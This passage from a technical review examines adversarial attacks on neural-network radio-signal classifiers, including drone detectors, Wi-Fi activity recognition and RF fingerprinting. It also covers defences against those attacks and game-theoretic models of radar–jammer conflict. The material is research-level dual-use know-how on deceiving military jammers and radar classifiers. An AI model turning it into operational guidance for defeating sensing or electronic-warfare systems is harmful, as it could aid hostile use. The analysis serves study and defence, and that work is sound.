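| YOLOv11 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 3.0% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 7.6% | 87.5% |

Results at 3 and 5 metres were similar, except that YOLOv9 missed only 71.5% of the signals at 3 metres. During the attack, the detectors missed at most 18.3% of the other drones' signals.

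The live and digital tests use different measures, so the attack's apparently greater strength over the air may not be a real difference. The live test counts a signal as missed if the detector's confidence falls below 0.4, whereas average precision, the digital measure, also includes weaker detections. The detectors' rankings differ too. Faster R-CNN had the lowest average precision under the digital attack but missed the fewest signals in the live one.

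Gazit and colleagues didn't transmit noise of equal power for comparison, so the evidence that the pattern itself hid the drone comes from the digital test. The other drones' signals survived, but they could also have survived a transmission that simply drowned out the target's channel, because the target stayed on a fixed channel while the others chose their own.

The three distances are also a weak test of range, because Gazit and colleagues adjusted the transmitter's power so that the perturbation arrived at the strength used in the digital tests. The drones were switched on but idle and stationary. The published live results cover only this drone model. In the digital tests on another model, the Mavic Pro, two of the five detectors still had a precision of 0.90 or more under attack.

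### An attack that follows the channel

In *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection*, Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026) designed GRAW to stop devices from working out what people in a room are doing from the way their movements disturb Wi-Fi signals. GRAW runs in the router and perturbs only the known pattern in each Wi-Fi packet that the receiver uses to estimate the channel. In a live test, it kept adjusting the perturbation as the channel changed.

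GRAW works without knowledge of the recogniser's design, window length or sampling rate, but it needs recordings of the activities to train a surrogate. A second network learns to imitate the perturbations that work on the surrogate, using only the latest channel measurements. On software-defined radios with two antennas each, generating a perturbation took 0.6 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds between updates.

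With the perturbation at 40% of the pattern's power, the recogniser misclassified more than half of the activities, while 99.7% of packets still arrived. The live success rates were similar to those computed from recordings, and slightly higher at low power. The team attributes the differences to distortion in the converters and small frequency mismatches.

The packet count also shows why an average bit error rate can mislead. About 3 bits in 10,000 were wrong, but the errors were concentrated in a few packets for which the receiver's channel estimate was very inaccurate. The same number of errors spread evenly would have spoiled about 91% of the 8,000-bit packets.

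GRAW can follow the channel because the device it deceives also transmits, so the router can estimate the outgoing path from the packets it receives. A jammer sends nothing while it listens, so a defender can't estimate the path to it this way. Once the jammer starts jamming, the defender can do so only if the jammer listens and transmits through the same antenna on the same frequency.

### Obstacles between the laboratory and the field

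Timing is the obstacle experimenters have studied most closely. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded ten commercial transmitters using LoRa, a low-power radio standard, and added perturbations to the recordings digitally. A LoRa packet opens with eight identical sections. The simulated attacker used the first two to find the packet's timing, then waited up to a millisecond before transmitting.

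This late but aligned perturbation did worse than one that covered the whole packet and better than one sent with no alignment. Extra power made up most of the loss. In the hardest test, with different devices and a different network design, it fooled one network on 81.7% of packets at 1.6% of the signal's power, while noise of the same power fooled that network on about 0.4%. But fingerprinting is an easy target because it depends on tiny traces that hardware leaves in the signal. Some of these networks failed when the perturbation had less than a thousandth of the signal's power, so the success rates don't carry over to modulation classifiers.

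The results also show that a pattern effective on many signals may not work from every starting point. To address this, Gazit and colleagues shifted their pattern during training. *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also presents an attack designed for devices that share no timing.

The phase of a separate transmitter's perturbation is just as hard to control, so *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021) treats it as random. Sandler and colleagues found it crucial to rotate the training signals at random while computing their patterns. But a receiver may be able to estimate a fixed pattern and subtract it, according to the 2021 paper. The pattern used against the drone detectors repeated 16 times in every picture.

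A constant rotation is easier to handle than one that changes within the window. Sandler and colleagues avoided this problem by joining their radios' clocks with a cable. Without the cable, a clock mismatch of one part per million would produce a 5 kHz frequency offset at 5 GHz. At ten million samples per second, a 1,024-sample window lasts about 0.1 milliseconds. In that time, a perturbation from a separate transmitter would turn by half a circle relative to the signal, so its end would push in the opposite direction from its start. An aircraft closing at 300 metres per second causes the same 5 kHz shift by its motion alone. The drone test is better evidence on this point, because the drones and the hostile transmitter had no common clock.

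Multipath means that a signal arrives several times, once directly and again after bouncing off objects. In a small room, an echo that travels 3 metres further arrives 10 nanoseconds late, which is a tenth of the interval between samples at ten million samples per second. The echo can weaken or rotate the perturbation but barely spreads it in time. An echo off a hillside that travels 300 metres further arrives ten samples late and adds a delayed copy to the original. The test at 16 feet without a direct path therefore provides little evidence about multipath outdoors.

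Amplifiers flatten the peaks of a signal when they run near full power, which may be necessary to extend a radio's range. If the same amplifier carries both the message and the perturbation, it can clip part of the perturbation and mix the two. Sending the perturbation from a separate transmitter avoids the mixing. None of these tests measured amplifier distortion on its own.

The receiver's processing is harder to predict, because the enemy chooses it. The receiver may filter out part of the perturbation, as in the simulations by Wen and colleagues, or sample at a different rate. A perturbation 1,024 samples long at ten million samples per second fills 1,280 samples in a receiver running at 12.5 million, so it no longer fits the window it was computed for. Sandler's and Gazit's teams set up both the perturbation and the receiver, so neither faced this problem. GRAW coped with unknown sampling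 rates, but in tests on recorded data.

### Radar hardware and operational jammers

Radar experiments have relied more on simulation. Of the radar studies covered here, *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) comes closest to a full test with real transmissions. One small radar on a moving stage scanned an object at close range while a second acted as the hostile transmitter. The study then used the measured data to simulate attacks on ten imaging methods. These methods produce a picture of the object, so the experiment doesn't test jamming recognition, which Xing and colleagues studied only in simulation.

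Recent work on radios also often does not transmit the attack signal over the air. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026), for example, adds its perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas, with perfect timing and frequency. The paper presents its result as a weakness in the receiver model, not an attack that someone could transmit.

None of these experiments used an operational jammer. The experimenters supplied their own classifiers and, as in the simulations, no jammer acted on the misclassifications. The distances were also much shorter than on a battlefield. Even the fingerprinting testbed in *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) fits inside a laboratory, with links of up to 18 metres and no direct path.

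The lack of such a test in these studies doesn't show that none has been done, because the results might be secret. A military laboratory that had fooled an enemy's jammer would have good reason not to publish, since the enemy could then retrain the model. It would also have reason to keep a failed attempt secret, because the enemy would learn that its jammer had resisted the attack. Cost and limits on what a laboratory may transmit are more likely than secrecy to explain the short distances, since testing a drone detector outdoors at 500 metres requires no classified equipment.

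## Tests of defences for signal classifiers

Most of the attacks described so far targeted an unprotected classifier. The classifier's owner, whether a jammer, a radar or a radio, can defend it by training it differently, cleaning up the signal first, looking for signs of tampering or combining several models. These defences differ from deliberate wrong actions, which protect a radio by corrupting its opponent's model. Tests of the classifier defences are mostly simulations that use modulation classifiers and the RadioML datasets.

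### Attacks that take the defence into account

A common way to test a defence is to compute perturbations on the unprotected classifier and then switch the defence on. This shows whether those perturbations still work, but not whether an adaptive opponent, who includes the defence in the calculation, could compute better ones.

*Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that most RadioML signals have their energy at low frequencies, while gradient-based perturbations spread across the band. Training a classifier on low-pass filtered signals raised its accuracy under two standard attacks by about 20% on average. However, filtering harmed single-sideband AM signals, removing about 90% of their power but only half the power of the perturbation.

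The opponent can counter the filter by computing the perturbation through a copy of it, as Wen and colleagues did. The filter more than halved the success of older attacks but hardly affected their attack. Testing with the older attacks alone would have overstated the protection the filter gives.

Keeping a defence secret may help a military user, but no simulation can show how long the secret will last, so it is safer to judge the defence by how it performs once the opponent knows about it.

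### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. It looks for the model values θ that solve

min_θ E [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the size of δ at most ε

L is again the loss for a signal x with correct label y and perturbation δ, and E is the average over the training signals. The inner maximum represents the deceiving side's search for the most harmful perturbation within the limit ε. In the outer minimum, the classifying side chooses the parameter values that minimise the average loss under those perturbations. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so the training program approximates it with a few gradient steps. It usually trains on clean signals as well, to preserve accuracy when nobody attacks.

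In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer this way and attacked it at an SNR of 10 dB. The transformer identified 86.3% of signals when the perturbation had a ten-thousandth of the signal's power, 82.2% at a thousandth and 63.1% at a hundredth. The test was fair because the defence consists entirely of the network's learned values, and the attack was white-box, so it used them.

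Adversarial training takes extra computing, but the finished network runs as fast as before. In Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, the training took 14.68 hours on a graphics processor. It also reduced accuracy on clean signals, probably by at least 16 percentage points. The published comparison implies that the trained network identified about 64% of clean signals from 24 modulation types, whereas the same classifier without this training identified 80% with a light denoiser in front of it.

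An opponent can respond to a defence by using a different kind of attack. Liu and colleagues trained their network against projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the perturbation within a fixed limit. The network's accuracy fell to 30% under DeepFool and 32% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Both of these attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

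### Adapting to new attacks and channels

Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, used meta-learning to try to prepare a classifier for unseen attacks. Meta-learning searches for starting parameter values that a few training steps can adapt to a new task. In each round, the program picks an attack method and a surrogate model and uses them to craft signals. It trains a copy of the classifier on some of these signals and measures the copy's errors on the rest. It then adjusts the starting values so that the next copy will adapt better.

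The second stage adapts the classifier to a new radio environment, where the receiver has many unlabelled signals but few labelled ones. An extra network is trained to predict from the classifier's internal features whether a signal came from the old environment or the new one. The classifier is trained to make features from the two environments indistinguishable while still separating the modulation types. This should favour features that don't depend on the channel.

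Owfi and colleagues trained classifiers on RadioML 2016.10a and tested them under attack on the 2018 version, which has harder channels. They used seven modulation types that appear in both datasets. The table shows the share of signals misclassified before and after this second stage.

| First-stage training | No adaptation | 5 labelled signals per type | 10 labelled signals per type |
|---|---|---|---|
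| None | 85.7% | 81.2% | 77.1% |
| Clean signals | 79.6% | 62.4% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Meta-learning | 53.6% | 46.5% | 39.1% |

The untrained network's 85.7% is what random guessing among seven types would give. Meta-learning clearly improves on ordinary adversarial training, but even the best network misclassifies nearly two signals in five. Every test combined an attack with a change of environment, so the results do not show how many errors the attack caused.

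Meta-learning took longer to train initially than ordinary adversarial training, 610 seconds against 420. It then adapted to about the same accuracy with 5 labelled signals per type in 0.46 seconds, compared with 15 signals and 1.75 seconds after ordinary adversarial training. Although that is quick for retraining a network, it is a long time in an engagement, because a radar sending a thousand pulses per second would send more than 400 before the update finished.

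The need for labelled signals is a bigger obstacle. These signals are pilots, whose content the receiver knows in advance. Only a friendly transmitter would supply them, so this kind of adaptation suits a radio protecting its own link better than a jammer or an eavesdropper. Adapting in the field also lets the opponent poison the signals used for the update.

The test attacks that Owfi and colleagues describe as unseen were only partly new. The researchers paired five attack methods with eleven surrogate designs, then used 50 of the 55 pairs for training and five for testing. Each method belonged to eleven pairs, so holding out five could not remove any method from training. The test surrogates did differ, because they had learned from the new dataset. But every perturbation came from a surrogate rather than the defended classifier, so the researchers did not test the defence against an adaptive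 opponent.

### Distillation for small devices

Adversarial training works less well on small networks. Zhang and colleagues found that a small transformer trained this way identified 50.8% of signals under the strongest perturbation, while a large one identified 63.1%. They therefore used distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from a large "teacher".

The teacher is a transformer that has already undergone adversarial training. For each signal, a transformer computes an attention map, a table of weights that sets how strongly each segment influences the others. The student receives the same crafted signals as the teacher, and its training penalises both wrong labels and differences between its attention maps and the teacher's. Earlier methods trained the student to copy only the teacher's final outputs.

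The student has 230,699 learned values and the teacher has 801,675, which take up about 0.9 and 3.2 megabytes in the usual four-byte format. At the strongest perturbation, the student identified about 63% of signals, roughly matching the teacher, while an unprotected network identified just under 40%. Methods that copied outputs scored about 10 points lower than the new method. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiments on a desktop graphics card, so the saving in time and energy on a small device is unknown.

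These attacks were also white-box and used the defended student's own gradients. A low error rate against such attacks can be misleading, because the student's loss changed only about a quarter as fast with its input as the unprotected network's. This may mean that the student is stable, or only that its gradients are a poor guide for the attacker. If they are a poor guide, perturbations computed on another network should do more damage than those computed on the student itself. When Zhang and colleagues tested this, the student identified 80% of signals under attacks transferred from a surrogate and 63% under the direct attack. This suggests that the gradients were still useful to the attacker and that much of the robustness is real. However, both of their attack methods follow the gradient within a fixed power limit, and an opponent could instead use a minimal-perturbation attack like those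 that defeated Liu and colleagues' network.

### Denoising before classification

A denoiser is meant to remove the perturbation before the signal reaches the classifier. Liu and colleagues trained theirs to predict the clean signal from a mixture of that signal and random noise. They used no crafted signals in training, so they didn't have to guess the opponent's method. Training took 1.21 hours, about a twelfth of the time adversarial training took.

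The user must set how much of the incoming mixture the denoiser treats as signal. If this share is too low, the denoiser erases useful detail, and if it is too high, the perturbation survives. The table gives the percentage of signals identified on the 2018 RadioML dataset at an SNR of 10 dB. The PGD, momentum and AutoAttack rows use the weakest perturbation tested, and the last two rows use the longest search.

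| Attack | Share 70% | Share 80% | Share 85% | Share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.4 |
| PGD | 39.0 | 45.0 | 42.3 | 37.9 |
| PGD with momentum | 39.4 | 39.2 | 34.6 | 29.5 |
| AutoAttack | 32.3 | 41.0 | 46.7 | 49.3 |
| DeepFool | 34.2 | 50.5 | 60.1 | 71.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 36.3 | 46.7 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

Liu and colleagues chose 85%. At that setting, they report that accuracy was higher than with adversarial training by at least 20.58% under PGD and 10.20% on clean signals. These gains are relative, so a 20.58% gain on an accuracy of about 35% is about seven percentage points. At the strongest PGD setting, the denoised classifier identified 37.1% of signals. The advantage was much larger under DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, where accuracy was about twice that of adversarial training.

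That larger advantage is also the least convincing. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner stop close to the point where the label changes, so almost any processing may push the altered signal back across the boundary. An opponent who expected a denoiser would use a stronger perturbation.

The relative strength of the attacks is also unexpected. AutoAttack combines four methods, including an improved version of PGD, so it should harm the system it targets at least as much as plain PGD does. At the 85% setting it did less harm than plain PGD, while the momentum version of PGD, known for transferring well between models, did the most. This pattern suggests that the attacks targeted the classifier alone and then had to transfer to the combination of denoiser and classifier.

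Liu and colleagues report no attack computed through the denoiser, though nothing obvious prevents one. The denoiser runs once per signal and adds no random noise, so a white-box opponent can treat it and the classifier as one longer network and take the gradient through both. Until someone tries this, the results measure the denoiser only against opponents who don't know about it.

They also give no running time. A receiver taking ten million samples per second fills almost 10,000 of these 1,024-sample windows each second, and the denoiser adds a pass through a six-layer transformer for every window the receiver classifies.

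### Detecting crafted signals

A detector leaves the signal unchanged and flags it as possibly crafted. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) proposed two statistical tests. The first uses the ratio of a signal's peak power to its average power. Frequency-shift keying has constant amplitude, so its ratio is 1. A perturbation with 1% of the signal's power has a tenth of its amplitude, and where the two are in phase, the power rises to 1.1² = 1.21 times the original. Ordinary noise also produces peaks, so the test compares the distribution of ratios in a batch of signals with the distribution in known clean ones. The second test compares the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each class in the same way.

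Both tests need enough signals for a reliable comparison. *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training* (2019) tried the second test on batches of 50, small enough for real-time use. The test became much less certain when the classifier was also defended by preliminary training as an autoencoder (a network that compresses signals and reconstructs them). The loss of certainty was worst for small batches and denser modulation schemes. A classifier that resists perturbations probably produces more normal-looking outputs, which gives the test less to detect, so the benefits of the two defences don't simply add up. Adesina and colleagues note in their review that the second test's effectiveness also depends on the waveform and the channel.

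Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, trained a neural network to check signals one at a time for attacks. It passed about 97% of clean signals and caught nearly all PGD attacks at medium and high strength, but was less accurate on Carlini–Wagner attacks.

A 3% false-alarm rate can be a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 signals are crafted and the detector catches all of them. It also flags 3% of the other 9,900, which is 297. About three out of four alarms are then false. If each alarm triggers a retreat to a weaker response, the detector may do more harm than the attack.

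After detecting an attack, Dong and colleagues estimate how much each sample position helped or hurt the correct classification, remove the most harmful positions, and briefly retrain the classifier on crafted signals without them. At the highest attack strength, this improved accuracy over the unprotected classifier by about 25% to 51%, depending on the gradient attack. The estimate uses 330 labelled signals subjected to the same attack as the unknown signals. With only 40 labelled signals, accuracy at the highest attack strength fell by 8.69%.

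An opponent can easily break that assumption by leaving the labelled signals alone, or by attacking them differently so that the repair removes the wrong positions. The published algorithm also generates all the attacked signals before it builds the repaired classifier, so the attacks could not take the repair into account. Dong and colleagues did not report an attack that tried to fool the detector and the classifier together. Such an attack would add a second term to its objective, rewarding perturbations that the detector scores as clean. In the abstract of their study, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller call both of their tests viable but do not mention an opponent who shapes the signal to pass them.

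### Ensembles of unlike models

An ensemble runs several models on the same signal and combines their outputs. It helps most when the models make different mistakes. In *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021) used four network designs: fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, and a mixture of the last two. They trained versions of each on I/Q samples and on the signal's frequency content.

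Perturbations computed on one version did not transfer directly to the other, and transfer between designs also varied a good deal. Sahay and colleagues therefore built the ensemble from the models that best resisted transferred attacks. On two datasets, it was substantially more accurate under attack than the defences they compared it with. Xing and colleagues also found that transfer varied between designs. In their radar simulations, perturbations transferred less well to transformers than to other networks.

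The cost grows with the number of models, since each one has to classify every signal. They can run in parallel, which limits the delay but requires more hardware. (Fusing several sensors also combines answers, but from receivers in different places with different channels.)

Sahay and colleagues designed the ensemble for black-box opponents who attack one model and hope the perturbation transfers to the others. An opponent who suspected an ensemble could train a surrogate for each member and compute one perturbation that raises all their losses. Converting samples to frequencies is a fixed mathematical operation, so the opponent could still compute gradients through it. In a similar attack, simulated by Kim and colleagues, one perturbation computed for two receivers fooled both. Those receivers' classifiers had the same design, so an ensemble of unlike models should be harder to defeat.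 Measuring how much harder would require an attack on all the members at once.

### Certified robustness by randomised smoothing

A better attack might still defeat any of these defences. Certified robustness rules this out for perturbations below a stated size, with a proof that none of them can change the model's answer.

The usual method for large networks is randomised smoothing. The receiver makes many copies of a signal, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it still mostly overlaps the original distribution and the majority can't change abruptly.

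If the classifier gives the leading answer with probability at least p when noise of standard deviation σ is added to each number, the majority answer cannot change under any perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the distribution lies. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. (A version that also uses the probability of the second most common answer can give a larger radius.)

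With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 0.23. A perturbation that changes each of 256 numbers by 0.05 has length 0.05 × √256 = 0.8. This is larger than R, so the certificate does not guarantee that the classifier will label the signal correctly, though it still might.

If the numbers in the signal have a typical size of 1, its length as a vector is √256 = 16, and the certified radius corresponds to a perturbation with about 0.02% of the signal's power. Many of the attacks in earlier sections used 1% or more, which here means a perturbation of length at least 1.6, seven times the certified radius.

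Raising σ can cover larger perturbations, but the added noise also makes the signal harder to classify. Covering a perturbation of length 0.8 with p still at 0.99 would require a σ of 0.34, which adds noise with 12% of the signal's power. This would limit the SNR at the classifier's input to about 9 dB, however clean the original signal. Covering a 1% perturbation would require noise with almost half the signal's power.

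In practice p would also fall, and the radius could shrink. If doubling σ to 0.2 lowered p to 0.85, R would be 0.2 × 1.04 = 0.21, slightly less than before. The added noise should do the most damage to dense schemes such as 64-QAM, whose points lie closest together.

The copies also take computing time. The receiver can only estimate p, so the certificate has to use a value that p almost certainly exceeds. Even if the classifier gives the same answer for every copy, it takes about 300 copies to establish with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99. With 20 unanimous copies, that lower bound drops to 0.86, which halves the radius to 0.11.

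Kim and colleagues applied smoothing to RadioML alongside their channel-aware attacks. Adding a little noise to the training signals improved accuracy at every perturbation strength, because it gave the network more varied examples to learn from. Larger amounts reduced accuracy. They ran the majority vote on individual signals but did not calculate a certified radius. They do not say whether they recomputed the attacks for the classifier trained with noise.

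Zhang and colleagues use a filter to reduce the accuracy lost to the added noise. A filter placed after the noise removes much of it before classification, and the certificate still holds because the proof works for any classifier, including one that starts with a filter. If the filter comes before the noise, the certified radius must be divided by the largest factor by which the filter can stretch the difference between two signals. They report better accuracy than ordinary smoothing or adversarial training on both clean and attacked signals.

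A certificate proves that no perturbation within its radius can change the classifier's answer, so no test against an adaptive opponent is needed there. It does not prove that the answer is correct, and a classifier that mislabels a clean signal can be certified to keep the wrong label. Beyond the radius, smoothing needs testing like any other defence. The opponent's best attack is probably to average the gradient over many noisy copies of the signal, much as Xing and colleagues averaged over distortions.

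### Safeguards outside the model

A system can also limit the harm from a wrong label by abstaining when the classifier is unsure, as Kim and colleagues' majority vote does. In one case, an attack had made 64-QAM look like 16-QAM, and 14 of 20 noisy copies gave the correct answer. If the two labels were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than 11% of the time, so the classifier abstained. It needed 15 matching copies to give an answer at the 95% confidence level. In another case, all 20 copies agreed, and the vote recovered the correct label. These examples show that the mechanism works but not how often it would catch a crafted signal. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) develops a rejection method for universal patterns like those that Sandler and colleagues stored in advance.

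The value of abstaining depends on what the jammer does next. If it falls back on plain noise, it loses at most the advantage of a matched waveform when it meets a crafted signal. If it stops transmitting, the opponent can defeat it by making the signal ambiguous, which is easier than forcing a particular wrong label.

A second safeguard compares the network's label with the result of conventional signal processing. BPSK uses two opposite phases. Squaring the signal doubles every phase, so the two become identical and the result contains a steady tone. A perturbation with 1% of the signal's power would hardly weaken that tone. A strong tone in the squared signal therefore makes a label of 64-QAM suspect. The opponent would have to change the structure that its own receiver uses to decode the message to remove the tone.

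This argument is plausible, but none of these studies tested such a cross-check against an informed opponent. The peak-power test by Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller comes closest, since it measures a physical property of the signal without using the classifier. Conventional methods are also generally less accurate than neural networks, so the two would sometimes disagree about clean signals, and each disagreement would cause a delay or an unnecessary fallback.

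The system can also restrict what a single label may trigger. Suppose a jammer always keeps half its power in plain noise and puts the other half into a waveform chosen according to the label. If the label is wrong and that waveform is useless, the jamming is only 3 dB weaker than plain noise at full power. If the label is right, the jammer loses part of the benefit of matching its waveform to the signal. A radar could require several consistent labels before it abandons a frequency, or vary its response at random so that the opponent can't rely on a particular mistake.

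Waiting for several labels before responding helps less when an opponent repeats the same pattern over similar signals, because the pattern will tend to cause the same error each time. If an attack succeeded on 20% of windows independently, three wrong labels in a row would occur less than 1% of the time, but repeated errors of this kind aren't independent and would produce such runs more often. The case for limiting responses has not been tested experimentally, because these studies, like those of the attacks, examined only the classifier's labels and not the jammer's responses to them.

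## Game theory and simulations of two learners in conflict

Suppose a radar and a jammer each choose one of three equally good frequencies for every pulse. Neither sees the other's choice in advance, and the jammer spoils the pulse if the choices match. A radar that chooses uniformly at random loses a third of its pulses, whatever the jammer does. Learning can't help the jammer, because earlier pulses contain no information about the next one.

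The jammer can protect itself in the same way. If it chooses uniformly at random, it hits a third of the pulses whatever the radar does. When both sides do this, neither gains by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The game is also zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can expect at least the equilibrium result, even against an opponent that adapts. *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* (2025) explains this for a radio that hops between channels to avoid a jammer.

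Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. Suppose the radar uses frequency A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. A jammer that learns this stays on A and hits half the pulses instead of a third, so the radar's exploitability is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. A radar that never changes frequency has an exploitability of 2/3, the highest possible in this game.

Regret is the gap between a player's results and those of the best single choice in hindsight. Suppose that over 90 pulses the jammer used A 60 times, B 20 times and C 10 times. A radar choosing at random would have lost about 30 pulses and one that stayed on C would have lost 10, so the random radar's regret is about 20 pulses. No jammer could have exploited the random strategy, but it failed to take advantage of a predictable opponent.

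### Deception as a move in a game

When the transmitter simulated by Erpek and colleagues takes wrong actions in 20% of slots, it gains against the learned jammer but loses against the sensing-based one. The four published throughputs, in packets per slot, define a small game. (The game and its solution are calculated here and do not come from the paper.)

| | Jammer uses its learned model | Jammer uses the sensing rule |
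|---|---|---|
| Transmitter acts normally | 0.050 | 0.140 |
| Transmitter deceives | 0.216 | 0.120 |

No cell of the table is stable. If the transmitter acts normally, the jammer does better with its learned model. The transmitter then gains by deceiving, the jammer switches to the sensing rule, the transmitter stops deceiving, and the jammer returns to the learned model. In equilibrium, both sides must randomise.

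Let q be the probability that the transmitter deceives. Its expected throughput is 0.050 + 0.166q against the learned model and 0.140 − 0.020q against the sensing rule. The jammer will pick whichever method gives the lower throughput, so the transmitter does best where the two are equal, at q = 0.090/0.186, or about 48%. By the same reasoning, the jammer does best using the learned model with probability 0.020/0.186, or about 11%. Equilibrium throughput is about 0.130. Adding the other deception levels in the published tables, or the random jammer, does not change this solution.

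So once the transmitter can deceive, the jammer should use the simple rule about 89% of the time. If it stopped using its learned model, it would concede at most 0.140 packets per slot instead of 0.130. The model is still useful mostly as a threat, since a transmitter that never deceived would deliver only 0.050 once the jammer switched back to the model. The transmitter gains much more from the option to deceive, which raises the throughput it can secure from 0.050 to 0.130, though that is still only 17% of what it delivers without a jammer.

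The exact percentages are uncertain because the difference between 0.140 and 0.120 is ten packets in a test of 500 slots, and some of it could be chance. The jammer would use its learned model 6% of the time if the true difference were half as large and 19% if it were twice as large, so in either case it would still mainly use the sensing rule.

The game also leaves out the jammer's power. A jammer with enough power to lower its sensing threshold and jam nearly every slot would have little need for the learned model even without deception, so the game describes only jammers that lack that power.

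The strongest assumption is about timing. Erpek and colleagues trained a new jammer at each level of deception, so the table applies only if each side keeps to its choice long enough for the jammer to gather data and retrain. The 48% is therefore a share of these long periods, not of individual slots. A transmitter that could see when the jammer had finished training might deceive only until then and act normally afterwards. The published results include no test of a jammer trained on false data against a transmitter behaving normally, so they can't show how much the transmitter would gain.

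### A radar game over several pulses

Li, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Anti-Jamming Game of Frequency Agile Radar*, simulated a larger game. The radar sends four pulses, each made of three sub-pulses, and chooses one of three frequencies for every sub-pulse, which gives it 27 options per pulse. The jammer, which protects the target, has five options. It can put narrow noise on any one of the three frequencies, spread noise over the whole band, or listen to the first sub-pulse and then jam the frequency it hears. The score is the probability that the radar detects the target.

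A jammer that listens before transmitting defeats a radar that picks a frequency at random and keeps it for the whole pulse. The radar can avoid the jamming by changing frequency partway through the pulse, so the game treats the sub-pulses separately.

The simulated target also reflects the three frequencies unequally. Its radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects, is 15 at A, 3 at B and 1 at C, so a jammer can exploit a radar that uses them evenly. Suppose, for simplicity, that an unjammed pulse scores 15, 3 or 1 and a jammed one scores nothing. Against a radar that chooses evenly, a jammer that stays on A holds the average score to 4/3. In equilibrium, the radar uses A for one sixth of its pulses and B for the rest, the jammer targets A five sixths of the time and B the rest, and the average score is 2.5. The radar mostly avoids its best frequency because the jammer is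 usually there.

The full game is too large to solve this way, because each side can base its choice on everything that has happened so far. Every pulse has 27 × 5 = 135 possible outcomes, so each side needs a plan for about 2.5 million situations.

Li and colleagues used counterfactual regret minimisation, a method with a record of success in poker. In each situation, the program adds up how much better each option would have done than the strategy it was using. It then chooses option a with probability

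π(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ_b R⁺(b)

where R⁺ is the accumulated regret, with negative values set to zero. If A, B and C have regrets of 6, 2 and −4, the program uses A 75% of the time, B 25% and C never. The word "counterfactual" refers to how the program weights each situation: by how likely the opponent's play makes it, as if the player itself had been trying to get there. The "deep" version uses neural networks to estimate the regrets, because visiting every situation in turn would take too long.

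They trained the radar and jammer against each other (self-play) with three algorithms. Exploitability fell faster with deep counterfactual regret minimisation than with neural fictitious self-play, in which each side learns to respond to the opponent's average past behaviour. The third algorithm, deep Q-learning, is a standard form of reinforcement learning used in much of the anti-jamming literature, but Li and colleagues report that it "may not always converge" in self-play.

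They also tested each algorithm against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The table shows the probability of detection after training, where a lower value is better for a learning jammer and a higher value is better for a learning radar.

| Opponent's habit | Learner | Deep counterfactual regret | Deep Q-learning | Fictitious self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar keeps one frequency throughout each pulse | Jammer | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
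| Radar never repeats a frequency within a pulse | Jammer | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Jammer uses only two frequencies | Radar | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Jammer always listens first | Radar | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Deep Q-learning did best in two of the four cases, once by a wide margin. A jammer facing the radar that never repeats a frequency could have held detection to 0.68, but the game-solving method left it at 0.89. So an algorithm that approaches equilibrium well is not always the best at exploiting a weak opponent. Li and colleagues call the simulations preliminary and give one figure per case with no measure of spread, so smaller differences in the table mean little.

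The learned strategies also look unfinished. Against the radar that keeps one frequency throughout the pulse, the jammer trained by counterfactual regret listened first 51% of the time and used wideband noise 36% of the time, in the only situation for which the paper lists the jammer's choices. Some single option is always at least as good as any mixture against a fixed opponent, so the jammer still had something to learn unless those two options were about equally good.

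### When two learners settle

Deep Q-learning estimates the value of each option and picks the one with the highest estimate. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that some algorithms of this type can't express a random strategy. In the three-frequency game, such a learner chooses a single frequency at any given time and has an exploitability of 2/3. When two of these learners play each other, the jammer moves to A because the radar is there, the radar moves to B, the jammer follows, and neither ever reaches the even mix.

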